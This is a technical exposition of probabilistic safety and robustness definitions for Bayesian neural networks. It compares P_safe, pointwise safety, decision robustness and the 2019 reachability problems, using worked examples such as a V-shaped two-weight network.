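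The V-shaped network is a Gaussian process, because each output is a weighted sum of two normal variables. At x* = 0 the output is always zero. With δ = 1.5, the output can fall by more than δ only if one of the weights is below −1.5, five standard deviations under its mean. The probability of this is about six in ten million. Probabilistic invariance also fails when the output rises by more than 1.5, so φ₂ is 0.292. The network is therefore almost certainly "safe" in the 2018 sense, even though it has an output above 1.5 in nearly three draws out of ten.

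Both definitions compare the network's outputs with its output at x*, which is random and changes from draw to draw. Suppose that T is [0.5, 1] and x* is 1. A draw with w₁ = 2 has outputs from 1 to 2, which are all within 1.5 of f(1) = 2, although some exceed 1.5. Invariance fails only if w₁ is above 3 or below −3, which has a probability of about 0.00003, while the output exceeds 1.5 somewhere in T with probability 0.159. Stability requires outputs to stay close to f(x*), which gives no protection if f(x*) is already wrong.

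When the region T is continuous, as when time is continuous, the event may not have a well-defined probability. Cardelli and colleagues ensure that it does by assuming that their process is separable, which roughly means that its values on a suitable countable set of inputs determine whether the event occurs.

### The two problems of 2019

Cardelli and colleagues note in their 2019 paper on Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) that the Gaussian-process results are only approximate for networks of ordinary size, with an error that nobody can compute. They therefore pose their problems directly for a BNN. They model these problems on probabilistic reachability and probabilistic safety, citing the 2008 work on hybrid systems and the 2016 work on chemical reactions.

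Let σ(f^w(x)) be the vector of softmax confidences that a sampled network gives at x. T is any bounded set of inputs and need not contain x*. It may be a box around x*, or a finite list of inputs that an attack has produced. Problem 1 is to compute

p₁ = P( ∃ x ∈ T such that |σ(f^w(x*)) − σ(f^w(x))|_p > δ | D ).

The network is robust at x* with probability at least 1 − η if p₁ ≤ η.

The bars denote a seminorm, a measure of size that follows the rules for length except that it can be zero for a nonzero vector. The user's choice of seminorm determines which changes count. Suppose the confidences in three classes are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at x* and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at x. The difference is (0.1, −0.1, 0). Its largest entry has size 0.1, its Euclidean length is 0.14, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 0.2. If δ = 0.15, only the sum is large enough to be a violation. A seminorm that measures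 only the third entry is zero here, so changes between the first two classes never count.

The threshold δ is the largest change allowed within one sampled network, and η is the largest allowed probability of drawing a network that exceeds δ. Reducing δ either raises p₁ or leaves it unchanged, while η only determines whether p₁ is acceptable. For example, the V-shaped network's failure probability of 0.292 would meet the requirement for η = 0.3 but not for η = 0.25. The ε in the 2018 definitions has the same role as η, as does the ε that Abate and colleagues use to select probabilistic safe sets of starting states.

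Problem 2 concerns the class instead of the confidences. Cardelli and colleagues treat the class m(x) as random even after the weights are fixed, and draw it according to the softmax confidences. Averaged over the weights, the probability of class h is

P( m(x) = h ) = E[ σ_h(f^w(x)) ].

If half of the sampled networks give a class a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, its probability is 0.7. Problem 2 is to compute

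p₂ = P( ∃ x ∈ T such that m(x*) ≠ m(x) | D ),

and the network is safe at x* with probability at least 1 − η if p₂ ≤ η.

p₁ depends only on model uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge of the weights. The random class adds data uncertainty, which comes from the process that generates the labels, for instance when an image is so blurred that competent people would label it differently. Suppose the training data determine the weights completely, and the resulting network gives two classes a confidence of 0.5 each at every input in T. Then p₁ is zero for every δ because the confidences never change. But the class drawn at x* may well differ from the class drawn at another input, so p₂ can be large. Its exact value depends on how the draws at different inputs are related, which the formula for a single input does not specify.

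In experiments on handwritten ones and sevens, Cardelli and colleagues found that Problem 2 behaves much like Problem 1 with an implicit δ, roughly the change in confidence that produces a misclassification. If there are two classes and the network predicts the one with the higher confidence, a sampled network with 90% confidence at x* must lose more than 40 percentage points before its prediction changes, while one with 60% must lose more than 10. The implicit δ therefore varies between test points and between draws of the weights, whereas Problem 1 uses the same δ for all of them.

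The names of the two problems can mislead readers from control engineering, where reachability means that a condition holds at some step and safety means that one holds at every step. Problems 1 and 2 both concern whether a condition holds for some input. The condition is on softmax values in Problem 1 and on classes in Problem 2. The names follow the work on fixed networks, where Ruan and colleagues used "reachability" for output values and Huang and colleagues used "safety" for classes. In control engineering terms, p₁ and p₂ are both reachability probabilities, and 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ are the matching safety probabilities.

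The umbrella term "probabilistic robustness" also changes meaning within the 2019 paper. The abstract defines it as the probability that an input with a different prediction exists, so a high value would be bad. In the experiments, robustness falls as T grows, so the plotted values must be the complement of that probability, and a high value is good.

### A fixed safe set

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. For a closed and bounded set T of inputs and a set S of outputs,

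P_safe(T, S) = P( ∀ x ∈ T, f^w(x) ∈ S | D ).

P_safe is the last row of the table at the start, and it is 0.708 for the V-shaped network. The quantifier is now "for all", so a high value is good: it means that every input in T is likely to have an output in S. One minus P_safe is the probability that at least one input in T has an output outside S. The definition doesn't use a probability distribution over the inputs, so a rare input counts as much as a common one.

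S is now the same for every draw of the weights. A sampled network that classifies a picture of a dog as a cat with the same confidence throughout T passes the test in Problem 1, but it fails if S is the set of outputs that mean "dog". The older requirement is a special case. If g^w(x) = f^w(x) − f^w(x*), then the outputs of f^w stay within δ of f^w(x*) exactly when those of g^w stay in a fixed ball of radius δ around zero. For Problem 1, g^w is the difference of the softmax vectors instead.

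For their method, Wicker and colleagues assume that linear constraints describe S:

S = { y : C_S · y + d_S ≥ 0 },

where each row of the matrix C_S and the vector d_S expresses one constraint. For the V-shaped network there is one, 1.5 − y ≥ 0. For the first of three classes, the constraints are y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0. Here y is the vector of scores before softmax, which makes no difference to the order of the classes but does matter for a requirement on confidences. With two classes, a confidence of at least 90% in the first means y₁ − y₂ ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which is linear. With three, it means e^(y₂−y₁) + e^(y₃−y₁) ≤ 1/9, and no finite list of linear constraints describes that set exactly.

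In a classification task, P_safe concerns the class that each sampled network scores highest. This class is not drawn at random, so P_safe reflects only model uncertainty. The same holds for regression, where P_safe concerns the function the network has learned and leaves out measurement noise. In one example, Wicker and colleagues train a BNN on 50 noisy measurements of the curve y = x³, with inputs between −4 and 4. They then ask for the probability that the sampled function stays between −5 and 5 for all inputs between −0.2 and 0.2. The true curve stays within 0.008 of zero there, so only a sampled function far from the truth can leave the permitted range. Noise alone would carry some measurements outside that range even if the curve were known exactly, but these do not count as violations.

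One can also look at the definition from the side of the weights. Let H be the safe weight set, which contains every w whose sampled network maps all of T into S. Then

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H p(w | D) dw,

so a question about infinitely many inputs becomes a question about the probability of one region in weight space. For the V-shaped network, H is the quarter-plane w₁ ≤ 1.5, w₂ ≤ 1.5. This view also removes the technical difficulty that arose for general random functions. If the activation functions are continuous, a network's output depends continuously on its weights. The weight vectors that map a given x into a closed set S then form a closed set. H is the intersection of these sets over all x in T, and any intersection of closed sets is closed, however many there are. Every closed set of weights has a probability, and so P_safe always exists.

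### How the names changed

The formula has stayed the same since 2020, but its name has changed. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues renamed it "probabilistic robustness", keeping the symbol P_safe, and presented it alongside "decision robustness", which concerns the decision based on the averaged prediction. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio also use the new name in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), and list "probabilistic safety problem" and "adversarial robustness problem" as alternatives.

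Batten and colleagues also narrow the specification, taking T to be a ball around a test point and S to be a half-space, the set of outputs that satisfy one linear constraint. One half-space can compare the correct class with only one other class, so ruling out every error among ten classes takes nine specifications. The nine safety probabilities give a lower bound on the probability that a sampled network meets all nine specifications, since the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the nine failure probabilities. They do not determine the exact probability, because the same draw may fail several specifications.

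Some later papers still use the older name, probabilistic safety. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) refers to the 2020 work as a guarantee on the probabilistic safety of BNNs. Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, apply the name and the symbol P_safe to a network that no single posterior describes. Several clients each train a BNN on their own private data, and a server averages one weight vector from each client to obtain the final network. P_safe is the probability that this averaged network is safe. The definition allows this because it works with any distribution over weights. The clients' own safety probabilities can't replace P_safe, because the average of several safe weight vectors can be unsafe. S and δ have different meanings in this paper, however.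 S is the set of safe weights, and δ is the margin by which the correct class's score must exceed every other score.

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the 2019 problems, calling them "robustness" and "safety". It changes the second by letting m(x) be the class with the highest confidence instead of a class drawn at random. The text still attributes the randomness of p₂ to both the weights and the noise in the data, as the 2019 paper did, but this is no longer correct because the weights alone now determine the class at every input. If a network has no uncertainty in its weights but nearly equal confidence in two classes, p₂ could be large under the old definition, but is 0 under the new one if the same class has slightly higher confidence throughout T.

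Some related terms refer to other random quantities. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) calls a set "(1 − η)-Bayesian forward invariant" if, from every starting point in it, the system stays in the set forever with posterior probability at least 1 − η. The unknown parameters are random but stay fixed over time, like the weights of a sampled network, but the index is again time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also computes a "safe probability", but for a fixed network with random input.

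## How the probabilistic definitions contain the deterministic ones

Cardelli and colleagues claim that the two problems in their 2019 paper generalise reachability and safety for fixed networks, and Wicker and colleagues claim the same for P_safe in their 2020 paper. One definition generalises another if it covers every case of the older one and gives the same answer there. A fixed network is a stochastic network whose distribution is a point mass, which puts all the probability on a single weight vector. So for a point mass, the new probability must exist and must equal 1 if the fixed network has the property and 0 if it doesn't. P_safe meets this condition, but one of the two problems from 2019 does not.

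### Regions of safe and unsafe weights

P_safe is the integral of the weights' density over the safe weight set H. Wicker and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. It follows from the definition of H, because a drawn network is safe exactly when its weight vector lies in H. If K is the set of all other weight vectors, those whose network has at least one unsafe output in T, then P_safe = 1 − P(K).

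For the V-shaped network with T = [−1, 1] and outputs up to 1.5 allowed, H is one of four quadrants of the weight plane:

| | w₁ ≤ 1.5 | w₁ > 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| w₂ > 1.5 | unsafe, probability 0.133 | unsafe, probability 0.025 |
| w₂ ≤ 1.5 | **safe (H), probability 0.708** | unsafe, probability 0.133 |

Adding a second layer makes the boundary of H curved, because weights from different layers multiply each other. Batten and colleagues use the network ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)) with two standard normal weights and the single input x = 1, and allow outputs up to 1. H then contains every pair in which at least one weight is zero or negative, and every positive pair with w₁w₂ ≤ 1. Its boundary is a hyperbola, and P_safe is about 0.948.

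A deterministic network corresponds to a distribution that puts all the probability on one weight vector w₀. This point mass has no density, so the integral has to be read as the probability of H, which is 1 if w₀ lies in H and 0 if it lies in K, the same result as the deterministic definition gives. For the V-shaped network, the probability is 1 with weights (1, 1) and 0 with weights (2, 1). Similarly, the probability of reaching a set U is the probability of the weight vectors whose networks send some input in T into U. For a point mass, it is 1 if the fixed network reaches U and 0 otherwise.

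Ruan and colleagues compute the largest output of a fixed network, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. The probabilistic definitions can express this too. Let M be the largest output on T, and let S contain all outputs up to t. Then P_safe = P(M ≤ t), so varying t gives the whole distribution of M. For the V-shaped network, M is the largest of 0, w₁ and w₂, and P(M ≤ t) is 0.25 at t = 1, 0.708 at t = 1.5 and 0.955 at t = 2. If both weights are fixed at 1, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 1, the maximum a deterministic tool would report. Problem 1 of the 2019 paper similarly gives the distribution of the largest change in confidence between x* and any input in T, with δ in place of t.

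Problem 2 does not reduce to the deterministic verdict when the weights are fixed, because it still draws the class at random. Suppose a fixed network with two classes gives the first class 90% confidence at x* and at least 60% everywhere in T. This network is safe by the definition of Huang and colleagues. The algorithm of Cardelli and colleagues draws a class for x* and then looks for the input in T where the confidence in that class is lowest. One time in ten it draws the second class. If the prediction at the lowest-confidence input is the class with the higher confidence, the check then fails, and the estimate of p₂ settles near 0.1 instead of 0. Drawing a class independently at every input would be worse, because softmax never gives a confidence of exactly 100%. A continuous region has infinitely many inputs, so with probability one at least one of them would get a different class from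 x*.

### Whether the probability exists

For continuous activation functions and a closed S, H is closed and therefore has a probability. A second argument for this also shows how P_safe relates to tests at finitely many inputs. Let x₁, x₂, … be a countable list of inputs in T that comes arbitrarily close to every point of T, such as the points with rational coordinates if T is a box. Suppose a sampled network maps every input on the list into S. Any other input in T is a limit of inputs on the list, so by continuity its output is a limit of outputs in S. That limit is in S because S is closed, so the network is safe on all of T. P_safe is therefore the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n inputs on the list have safe outputs.

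That probability can only fall or stay the same as n grows, so a finite test set gives a value that is either exact or too high. For the V-shaped network, testing only the inputs −0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.9999, −0.9 and 0.9 gives 0.826, and −0.99 and 0.99 gives 0.720. The values approach 0.708 even if the list never includes the endpoints −1 and 1.

The argument requires S to be closed. If S contained only outputs strictly below 1.5, the weights (1.5, 1) would be safe at every input between −1 and 1 but unsafe at 1. P_safe still exists when S is open, provided T is closed and bounded. If all outputs lie in S, they stay there when the weights change slightly, so H is open and therefore has a probability.

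A Gaussian process has no weight vector, and its definition specifies only the joint distribution of its values at finite lists of inputs. This may not determine what happens on a whole interval. For example, suppose one random function is zero everywhere on [0, 1], and another is zero except at one point, chosen uniformly at random, where it equals 1. On any finite list of inputs, both functions are zero with probability one, so their joint distributions are identical. But the second function always exceeds 0.5 somewhere on the interval, while the first never does. Cardelli and colleagues' 2018 paper rules out functions of the second kind by assuming separability. A Bayesian neural network with continuous activation functions doesn't need this assumption, because each draw of the weights gives a continuous function.

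### When P_safe can be exactly 0 or 1

If S is closed, K is open. A Gaussian distribution with some variance in every direction of weight space gives positive probability to every nonempty open set, so P_safe can equal 1 only if K is empty, meaning that every weight vector is safe. This happens for the V-shaped network if T contains only the input 0, where the output is always zero. It cannot happen for a network whose last layer is a weighted sum with a bias, unless S allows every output, because setting that layer's weights to zero and its bias to a forbidden value makes the network unsafe at every input.

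The same construction with a bias well inside S gives a safe network, which stays safe under small changes to its weights if T is bounded. So P_safe is not 0 either, unless S has no interior. A typical Gaussian posterior therefore never gives exactly 0 or 1, the two deterministic answers. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* that Bayesian networks are "usually unsafe by default".

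They respond by changing the distribution. They look for a distance ε such that every weight vector within ε of the mean in each coordinate is safe, and reject all draws outside this box. The remaining distribution has P_safe = 1, but it is no longer the posterior, and the rejected part can be large. With 100 independent weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean contains 95.4% of each weight's distribution but less than 1% of the joint distribution. One can still sample from such a box efficiently by truncating each weight's distribution separately, but the resulting network represents less uncertainty than the training data justified.

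Narrower and narrower Gaussians approach a point mass, but P_safe does not always approach the deterministic verdict. For the V-shaped network with the same standard deviation σ for both weights:

| Mean weights | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.1 | Fixed at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.708 | 0.955 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.421 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0.133 | 0.022 | below 0.001 | 0 |

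In the middle row, the mean lies on the edge of H, so half of the draws have w₁ above 1.5 however small σ is. The probabilistic definitions reduce exactly to the deterministic ones when the posterior is a point mass, but a nearly certain posterior can give a very different result if its mean is only just safe.

Monte Carlo dropout samples from a finite set of networks. If dropout can switch off k units, there are at most 2^k networks, and P_safe is the total probability of the safe ones, which can be exactly 0 or 1. Suppose dropout deletes each weight of the V-shaped network with probability ½. If the weights are (1, 1), all four networks are safe and P_safe = 1, although K is not empty. If the weights are (2, 1), the network is safe only when dropout deletes the first weight, so P_safe = 0.5.

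In experiments on handwritten digits, Cardelli and colleagues found that the estimated robustness of dropout networks fell abruptly from 1 to 0 as the input region grew, while it changed smoothly for the other two approximations. They suspect that dropout underestimates the uncertainty in the weights. The number of dropout masks is finite, but that alone does not explain the abrupt drop, because 512 hidden units allow about 10^154 masks. The estimates had an error margin of 0.075, so an estimate of 1 does not show that every mask is safe.

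Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also produces a finite list of weight vectors. Wicker and colleagues (2023) compute P_safe by treating this list as the posterior, so the result is 1 if every network on the list is safe. With a Gaussian prior and a softmax likelihood, however, the true posterior has positive density everywhere, so by the argument above its P_safe is below 1 for any network with an output bias.

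### The network with mean weights

The network with mean weights can be safe even when P_safe is low, so checking it is not a reliable substitute for verifying the whole distribution, though it takes much less computation. The V-shaped network with both weights at their mean of 1 never exceeds 1 on T, so it is safe, but P_safe is 0.708. For the function max(w₁x₁, …, w₁₀x₁₀), with ten independent weights of the same kind and all inputs between 0 and 1, the mean network is again safe, but P_safe is 0.841^10, or about 0.18.

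The error can also go the other way. Let

f(x) = max(w₁x, 0) + max(w₂x, 0),

with standard normal weights, T = [1, 2], and outputs of at least 0.1 required. Both means are zero, so the mean network always returns 0 and is unsafe. For a sampled network the smallest output on T is at x = 1, where it equals max(w₁, 0) + max(w₂, 0). This is below 0.1 in three cases: neither weight is positive (probability 0.25), only one is positive and it is below 0.1 (0.040), or both are positive and add up to less than 0.1 (0.001). P_safe is therefore about 0.71, almost the same as for the V-shaped network, whose mean weights are safe.

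If H were convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, a Gaussian posterior with an unsafe mean would have a P_safe of at most ½, because a flat boundary through the mean would have all of H on one side. Neural networks rarely have a convex H, and Wicker and colleagues note that in general it is not even connected. For example, flipping the signs of both weights in the network w₂ · tanh(w₁x) leaves the function unchanged. If the output at x = 1 must be at least 0.5, H therefore consists of two separate regions, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. A posterior concentrated equally around (2, 2) and (−2, −2) has a P_safe near 1, but its mean is (0, 0), which is unsafe because the output there is 0.

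### Why computing P_safe is hard

Computing P_safe exactly for every distribution is at least as hard as deterministic verification, because a fixed network can be represented as a point mass at its weights, for which P_safe is 1 if the network is safe and 0 otherwise. Restricting the distributions to Gaussian posteriors makes the problem hardly any easier. If a fixed network is safe or unsafe by some known margin, a sufficiently narrow Gaussian around its weights gives a P_safe near 1 or 0, so a rough estimate of P_safe is enough to tell whether the network is safe.

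Batten and colleagues argue that computing P_safe exactly is infeasible even for moderately sized networks, because checking a single weight vector is NP-complete. Adding up the probability of H can also be hard, even when checking a weight vector is trivial. For example, if a network has no hidden layers and T contains only the input 0, the output is the bias vector. If the bias is uniformly distributed over a box that contains the polytope S, checking one draw only requires testing a few linear inequalities, but P_safe is the fraction of the box that S fills. Computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard, according to *Efficient computation of the volume of a polytope in high-dimensions* (2022). Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

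Dropout leads to the same difficulty. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a fixed network violates a specification is #P-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network so that each true/false assignment satisfying the formula becomes one violating input. Random units can replace these inputs if the network has one hidden unit with the constant value 1 for each variable in the formula, and dropout keeps each unit with probability ½. P_safe is then the fraction of assignments that do not satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly means counting the assignments that do. The proof reuses the 2017 construction in which Sälzer and Lange found a gap, but the gap concerns inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which dropout never produces.

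Both examples have only one input in T. With a larger region, each weight vector in the count also requires a proof that covers every input in T. A single unsafe input is enough to prove that a fixed network is unsafe, but proving that P_safe is low requires evidence about a large part of weight space.

Many weight vectors can sometimes be checked together. Batten and colleagues note that standard exact solvers for fixed networks rely on linear constraints, whereas variable weights introduce products of weights and unit values. Lechner and colleagues avoid these products when the weights range over a box. The value h of a ReLU unit is never negative, so a weight between a and b contributes between a·h and b·h, and both limits are linear in h. Checking whether a whole box lies inside H is therefore the same type of problem as verifying a fixed network. However, H is not a box, and computing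 its probability exactly would require covering all of it with boxes.

Approximating the probability of safety is easier with random draws. One can draw weight vectors, verify each sampled network and use the fraction that is safe as the estimate. The number of draws needed for a given error and confidence does not depend on the number of weights, so most of the computation is in the deterministic verifier. Randomness also helps in approximating the volume of convex bodies. According to *Computing Gaussian and exponential integrals in R^n* (2026), this is provably difficult without randomness if an algorithm can only test whether a given point lies inside the body, while randomised methods do very well. A network verifier likewise tests whether a given weight vector lies in H, but H need not be convex, because one can sample from the weight distribution directly. Small failure probabilities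 still require a lot of computation, since detecting a failure that occurs in one draw out of a million takes on the order of a million verifications.

### Choosing the threshold η

The user must choose a threshold, η, to turn P_safe into a verdict. In the 2019 paper by Cardelli and colleagues, η is the highest acceptable probability of failure, but in the 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues, it is the lowest acceptable P_safe. A value of 0.05 in the first therefore corresponds to 0.95 in the second. Under the 2023 convention, a safe fixed network passes for every η and an unsafe one fails for every η above zero, so users of deterministic verification don't need to choose η. With a Gaussian posterior, η = 1 is usually unattainable, so the user has to accept some probability of drawing an unsafe network.

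How serious a P_safe below 1 is depends on how the draws are used. Lechner and colleagues object that a 99.9% safety guarantee is not enough for an autonomous vehicle if millions of vehicles are on the road. Suppose there are one million vehicles and P_safe is 0.999. If each vehicle has its own independent draw, about 1,000 of them carry an unsafe network. If they all share one draw, there is a 99.9% chance that none is unsafe and a 0.1% chance that all are. The expected number of unsafe networks is 1,000 in both cases, and P_safe does not distinguish them. If a vehicle instead draws new weights for every decision, the probability that 1,000 draws in a row are all safe is only 0.37. An unsafe draw does not always lead to an unsafe output, since the inputs that actually occur may be harmless, but an attacker who can search T for each draw will look for inputs that do cause one.

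Requiring each region to meet a probability threshold is also weaker than requiring all regions together to meet it. For a fixed network, proofs of safety on the left and right halves of T combine into a proof for the whole of T, but probabilistic guarantees at a given threshold do not combine this way. The V-shaped network has a safety probability of 0.841 on each half and 0.708 on the whole, so at η = 0.8 both halves pass but the whole fails. The values for the halves alone show only that the probability for the whole lies between 0.683 and 0.841. The lower limit comes from adding the failure probabilities, which is also how Wicker and colleagues treat input sets made of several separate boxes. With this method, a probability of 0.9999 on each of 100 regions is enough to guarantee 0.99 over all of them.

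The verdict also depends on the prior and on the approximation to the posterior. On the same images, Cardelli and colleagues obtained different robustness probabilities from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and dropout, although the three methods had similar accuracy. With the same training data, a network can therefore pass for a given η under one approximation and fail under another. Choosing η does not determine which of the two distributions to trust.

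## All inputs at once, one input at a time, and the averaged prediction

P_safe is the probability that a random draw of the weights gives a safe output for every input in T. Two other quantities are easy to mistake for it. The pointwise safety probability, P(f^w(x) ∈ S), is the probability that a sampled network is safe at a single input x, and its lowest value over T describes the worst input. The averaged prediction is the mean output over all draws or, for a classifier, the mean confidence in each class. It is deterministic, so it either stays in S for every input in T or does not.

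The three criteria give different results for the V-shaped network with T = [−1, 1] and outputs up to 1.5 allowed. The inputs 1 and −1 are each safe with probability 0.841, the lowest value for any single input in T. The probability that all inputs are safe at once, P_safe, is 0.708. The averaged prediction is |x|, which never exceeds 1 on T and is therefore safe everywhere.

### From single inputs to the whole region

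A network that is safe on all of T is also safe at any particular input x in T. The probability of the first event therefore cannot exceed that of the second:

P_safe(T, S) ≤ P(f^w(x) ∈ S) for every x in T.

Since this holds for every x, P_safe is at most the lowest pointwise value. Wicker and colleagues also prove this bound in their 2020 paper. The two are equal if every draw that fails anywhere in T also fails at the input with the lowest pointwise value.

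The gap between them can be large. In their 2018 paper on Gaussian processes, Cardelli and colleagues consider ten inputs whose outputs are independent and each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is 0.85^10, or about 0.197. They criticise earlier work on controllers because its requirements, written in a probabilistic temporal logic, do not account for all the points in a set together.

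Failures at different inputs need not be independent. If the same draws fail at all ten inputs, the joint probability is 0.85. If the failures overlap as little as possible, the joint probability is 0, because 10 × 0.15 is more than 1 and the failures cover every draw. So when the probability is 0.85 at each input, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.85.

The V-shaped network allows us to change the dependence while leaving every single input exactly as it was. Its output at any input depends on only one of the two weights. As long as each weight on its own stays normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the distribution of the output at every input stays the same, but P_safe does not:

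| Relation between the weights | Lowest pointwise value | P_safe |
|---|---|---|
| opposed, w₂ = 2 − w₁ | 0.841 | 0.683 |
| independent | 0.841 | 0.708 |
| jointly normal with correlation 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.745 |
| equal, w₂ = w₁ | 0.841 | 0.841 |

When the weights are opposed, one exceeds 1.5 exactly when the other is below 0.5, so no draw fails at both ends and the probability of failing at either end is the sum of the two failure probabilities. When the weights are equal, every failing draw fails at both ends. The pointwise distributions therefore do not determine P_safe. Tests that each use a new draw and a single input cannot distinguish these four networks, however many are run. An approximate posterior can also have the right distribution for each weight and still give the wrong P_safe. Variational inference often treats the weights as independent, which would give 0.708 in all four cases.

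With a continuous region, the pointwise values can be almost perfect while P_safe is zero. Let u be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let

f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − u| / 0.01),

a narrow tent of height 1 centred at u. Three ReLU units with biases that depend on u can compute it. Let T be [0, 1] and allow outputs up to 0.5. Every draw is unsafe, because the output at x = u is 1, so P_safe is 0. But a fixed input is unsafe only if u falls within 0.005 of it, so each input is safe with probability at least 0.99. The averaged prediction never exceeds 0.01. Every sampled network has an adversarial example here, but in a different place each time.

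### Random classes and fresh noise

For the same reason, Problem 2 in the 2019 paper by Cardelli and colleagues has no definite answer until someone specifies how the randomly drawn classes at different inputs depend on each other.

In the earlier example, a fixed network's confidence in the first of two classes is 90% at x* and falls to 60% elsewhere in T. The 2019 algorithm gives p₂ = 0.1, and independent draws at every input give p₂ = 1. A third rule draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and assigns the first class wherever the confidence exceeds r. The class then changes somewhere in T if r lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so p₂ = 0.3. Independent draws and the shared number both give each class the correct probability at each individual input.

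The right rule depends on where the randomness comes from. If people disagree about a blurred image, the same person will probably still give the same label to two nearly identical copies. This is closer to using one random number for both copies than to drawing one independently for each.

Networks that inject noise or leave dropout on raise the same problem when they draw new noise for every query. Two queries then evaluate different functions, even if the input is the same. Read literally, "for all x in T" refers to infinitely many independent draws. If infinitely many inputs each fail with a probability above some fixed positive number, the probability that none fails is zero.

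A useful specification for a network that draws new weights for each query has to limit the number of queries, n. Let p be the lowest pointwise safety probability. Whatever happened in earlier queries, the next one fails with probability at most 1 − p, so an attacker's best strategy is to repeat the worst input, and the network stays safe through all n queries with probability p^n. For the V-shaped network, this probability is 0.841 after one query, 0.708 after two, 0.595 after three and 0.18 after ten. If the network instead keeps one draw for all queries, the probability never falls below P_safe = 0.708, however many queries the attacker makes.

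Some networks combine both kinds of randomness, such as weights drawn once and noise drawn for each query. For any fixed weight vector, the queries are independent, so we can calculate the probability of safety for each weight vector and then average over the weights. A safety specification for a stochastic network must therefore include T, S and which random quantities the queries share.

### What the attacker knows

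The three quantities also correspond to three attackers, each of whom knows the distribution of the weights and wins if the input they choose from T has an unsafe output.

- An attacker who sees the drawn weights before choosing an input wins whenever the sampled network has any unsafe input, which happens with probability 1 − P_safe.
- An attacker who must choose the input before the draw can only pick the worst input on average, and wins with probability one minus the lowest pointwise value.
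- If the system uses the averaged prediction, chance plays no part. The attacker wins if that prediction leaves S anywhere in T.

Seeing the weights raises an attacker's chance of winning from 15.9% to 29.2% against the V-shaped network, and from 1% to 100% against the tent. The increase for the V-shaped network comes from draws in which only one arm of the V is too steep and an attacker who can't see the weights has chosen the other side.

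Keeping the weights secret gives little protection if the attacker can query the same draw repeatedly and see the results. Two queries, at 1 and −1, are enough to find any failure of the V-shaped network. For the tent, a hundred inputs spaced 0.01 apart will almost certainly include an unsafe one.

Drawing new weights for every query prevents the attacker from learning about the current draw, but each draw is another chance to fail. With a new tent for each query, the network stays safe for a hundred queries with probability 0.99^100, or 0.37, whereas a fixed tent would almost certainly fail. For the V-shaped network, redrawing makes failure more likely from the third query onwards. Which policy is safer depends on how many draws have any unsafe input and how hard those inputs are to find.

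### Decision robustness

Most Bayesian classifiers do average. They take the mean confidence in each class over many draws and return the class with the highest mean. In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues define a property for this case. Let ŷ(x) be the decision that minimises the expected loss at x, given the network's uncertainty. Under squared loss, this is the mean output E[f^w(x)]. If every misclassification costs the same, it is the class with the highest mean confidence. The network has decision robustness if

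ŷ(x) ∈ S for all x in T.

This is a yes-or-no property, so it needs no threshold η.

A high P_safe does not guarantee that the averaged prediction is safe. Suppose that throughout T, 60% of the sampled networks give class A a confidence of 55% and the other 40% give it only 5%, with class B taking the rest. If S is the set of outputs that favor class A, then P_safe is 0.6, and so is the pointwise safety probability at every input in T. But the mean confidence in A is 0.6 · 0.55 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.35, so the decision is B. This happens because the majority favors A by a small margin, while the minority favors B by a large one.

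Decision robustness can also hold when P_safe is zero, and sometimes this is desirable. A network should not have high confidence in any class it has learned when an image belongs to none of them. Let S contain the confidence vectors with no entry above 75%. If half of the sampled networks are 95% confident in one class and the other half are 95% confident in another, every network violates this requirement, so P_safe is zero. The averaged confidences are both 50%, which meet the requirement and correctly indicate uncertainty about the class. Disagreement between draws is the main way a Bayesian network represents model uncertainty, and P_safe counts it here as a failure.

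One might still hope to derive a guarantee for the average from P_safe. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues stated such a relation for safe sets of the form S = { y : y_i > a } with a > 0:

a · P_safe(T, S) ≤ lowest value over T of E[f_i^w(x)].

Their proof relies on Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random number exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a. But a network's output can be negative, including for classifiers, where the paper defines f^w(x) as the scores before softmax. Suppose the score for class i is a single standard normal draw, the same at every input. With a = 1, P_safe is 0.159 and the mean score is 0, so the inequality would require 0.159 ≤ 0, which is false.

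The mean can be far below zero even when P_safe is high. If v is standard normal and the score is 2 − 100 · ReLU(v − 1), the score exceeds 1 with probability 0.84, but its mean is about −6.3. Rare draws with very low scores outweigh all the others. If the outputs cannot fall below some number L, with L ≤ a, the correct bound is

E[f_i^w(x)] ≥ a · P_safe + L · (1 − P_safe),

and the stated inequality is the case L = 0.

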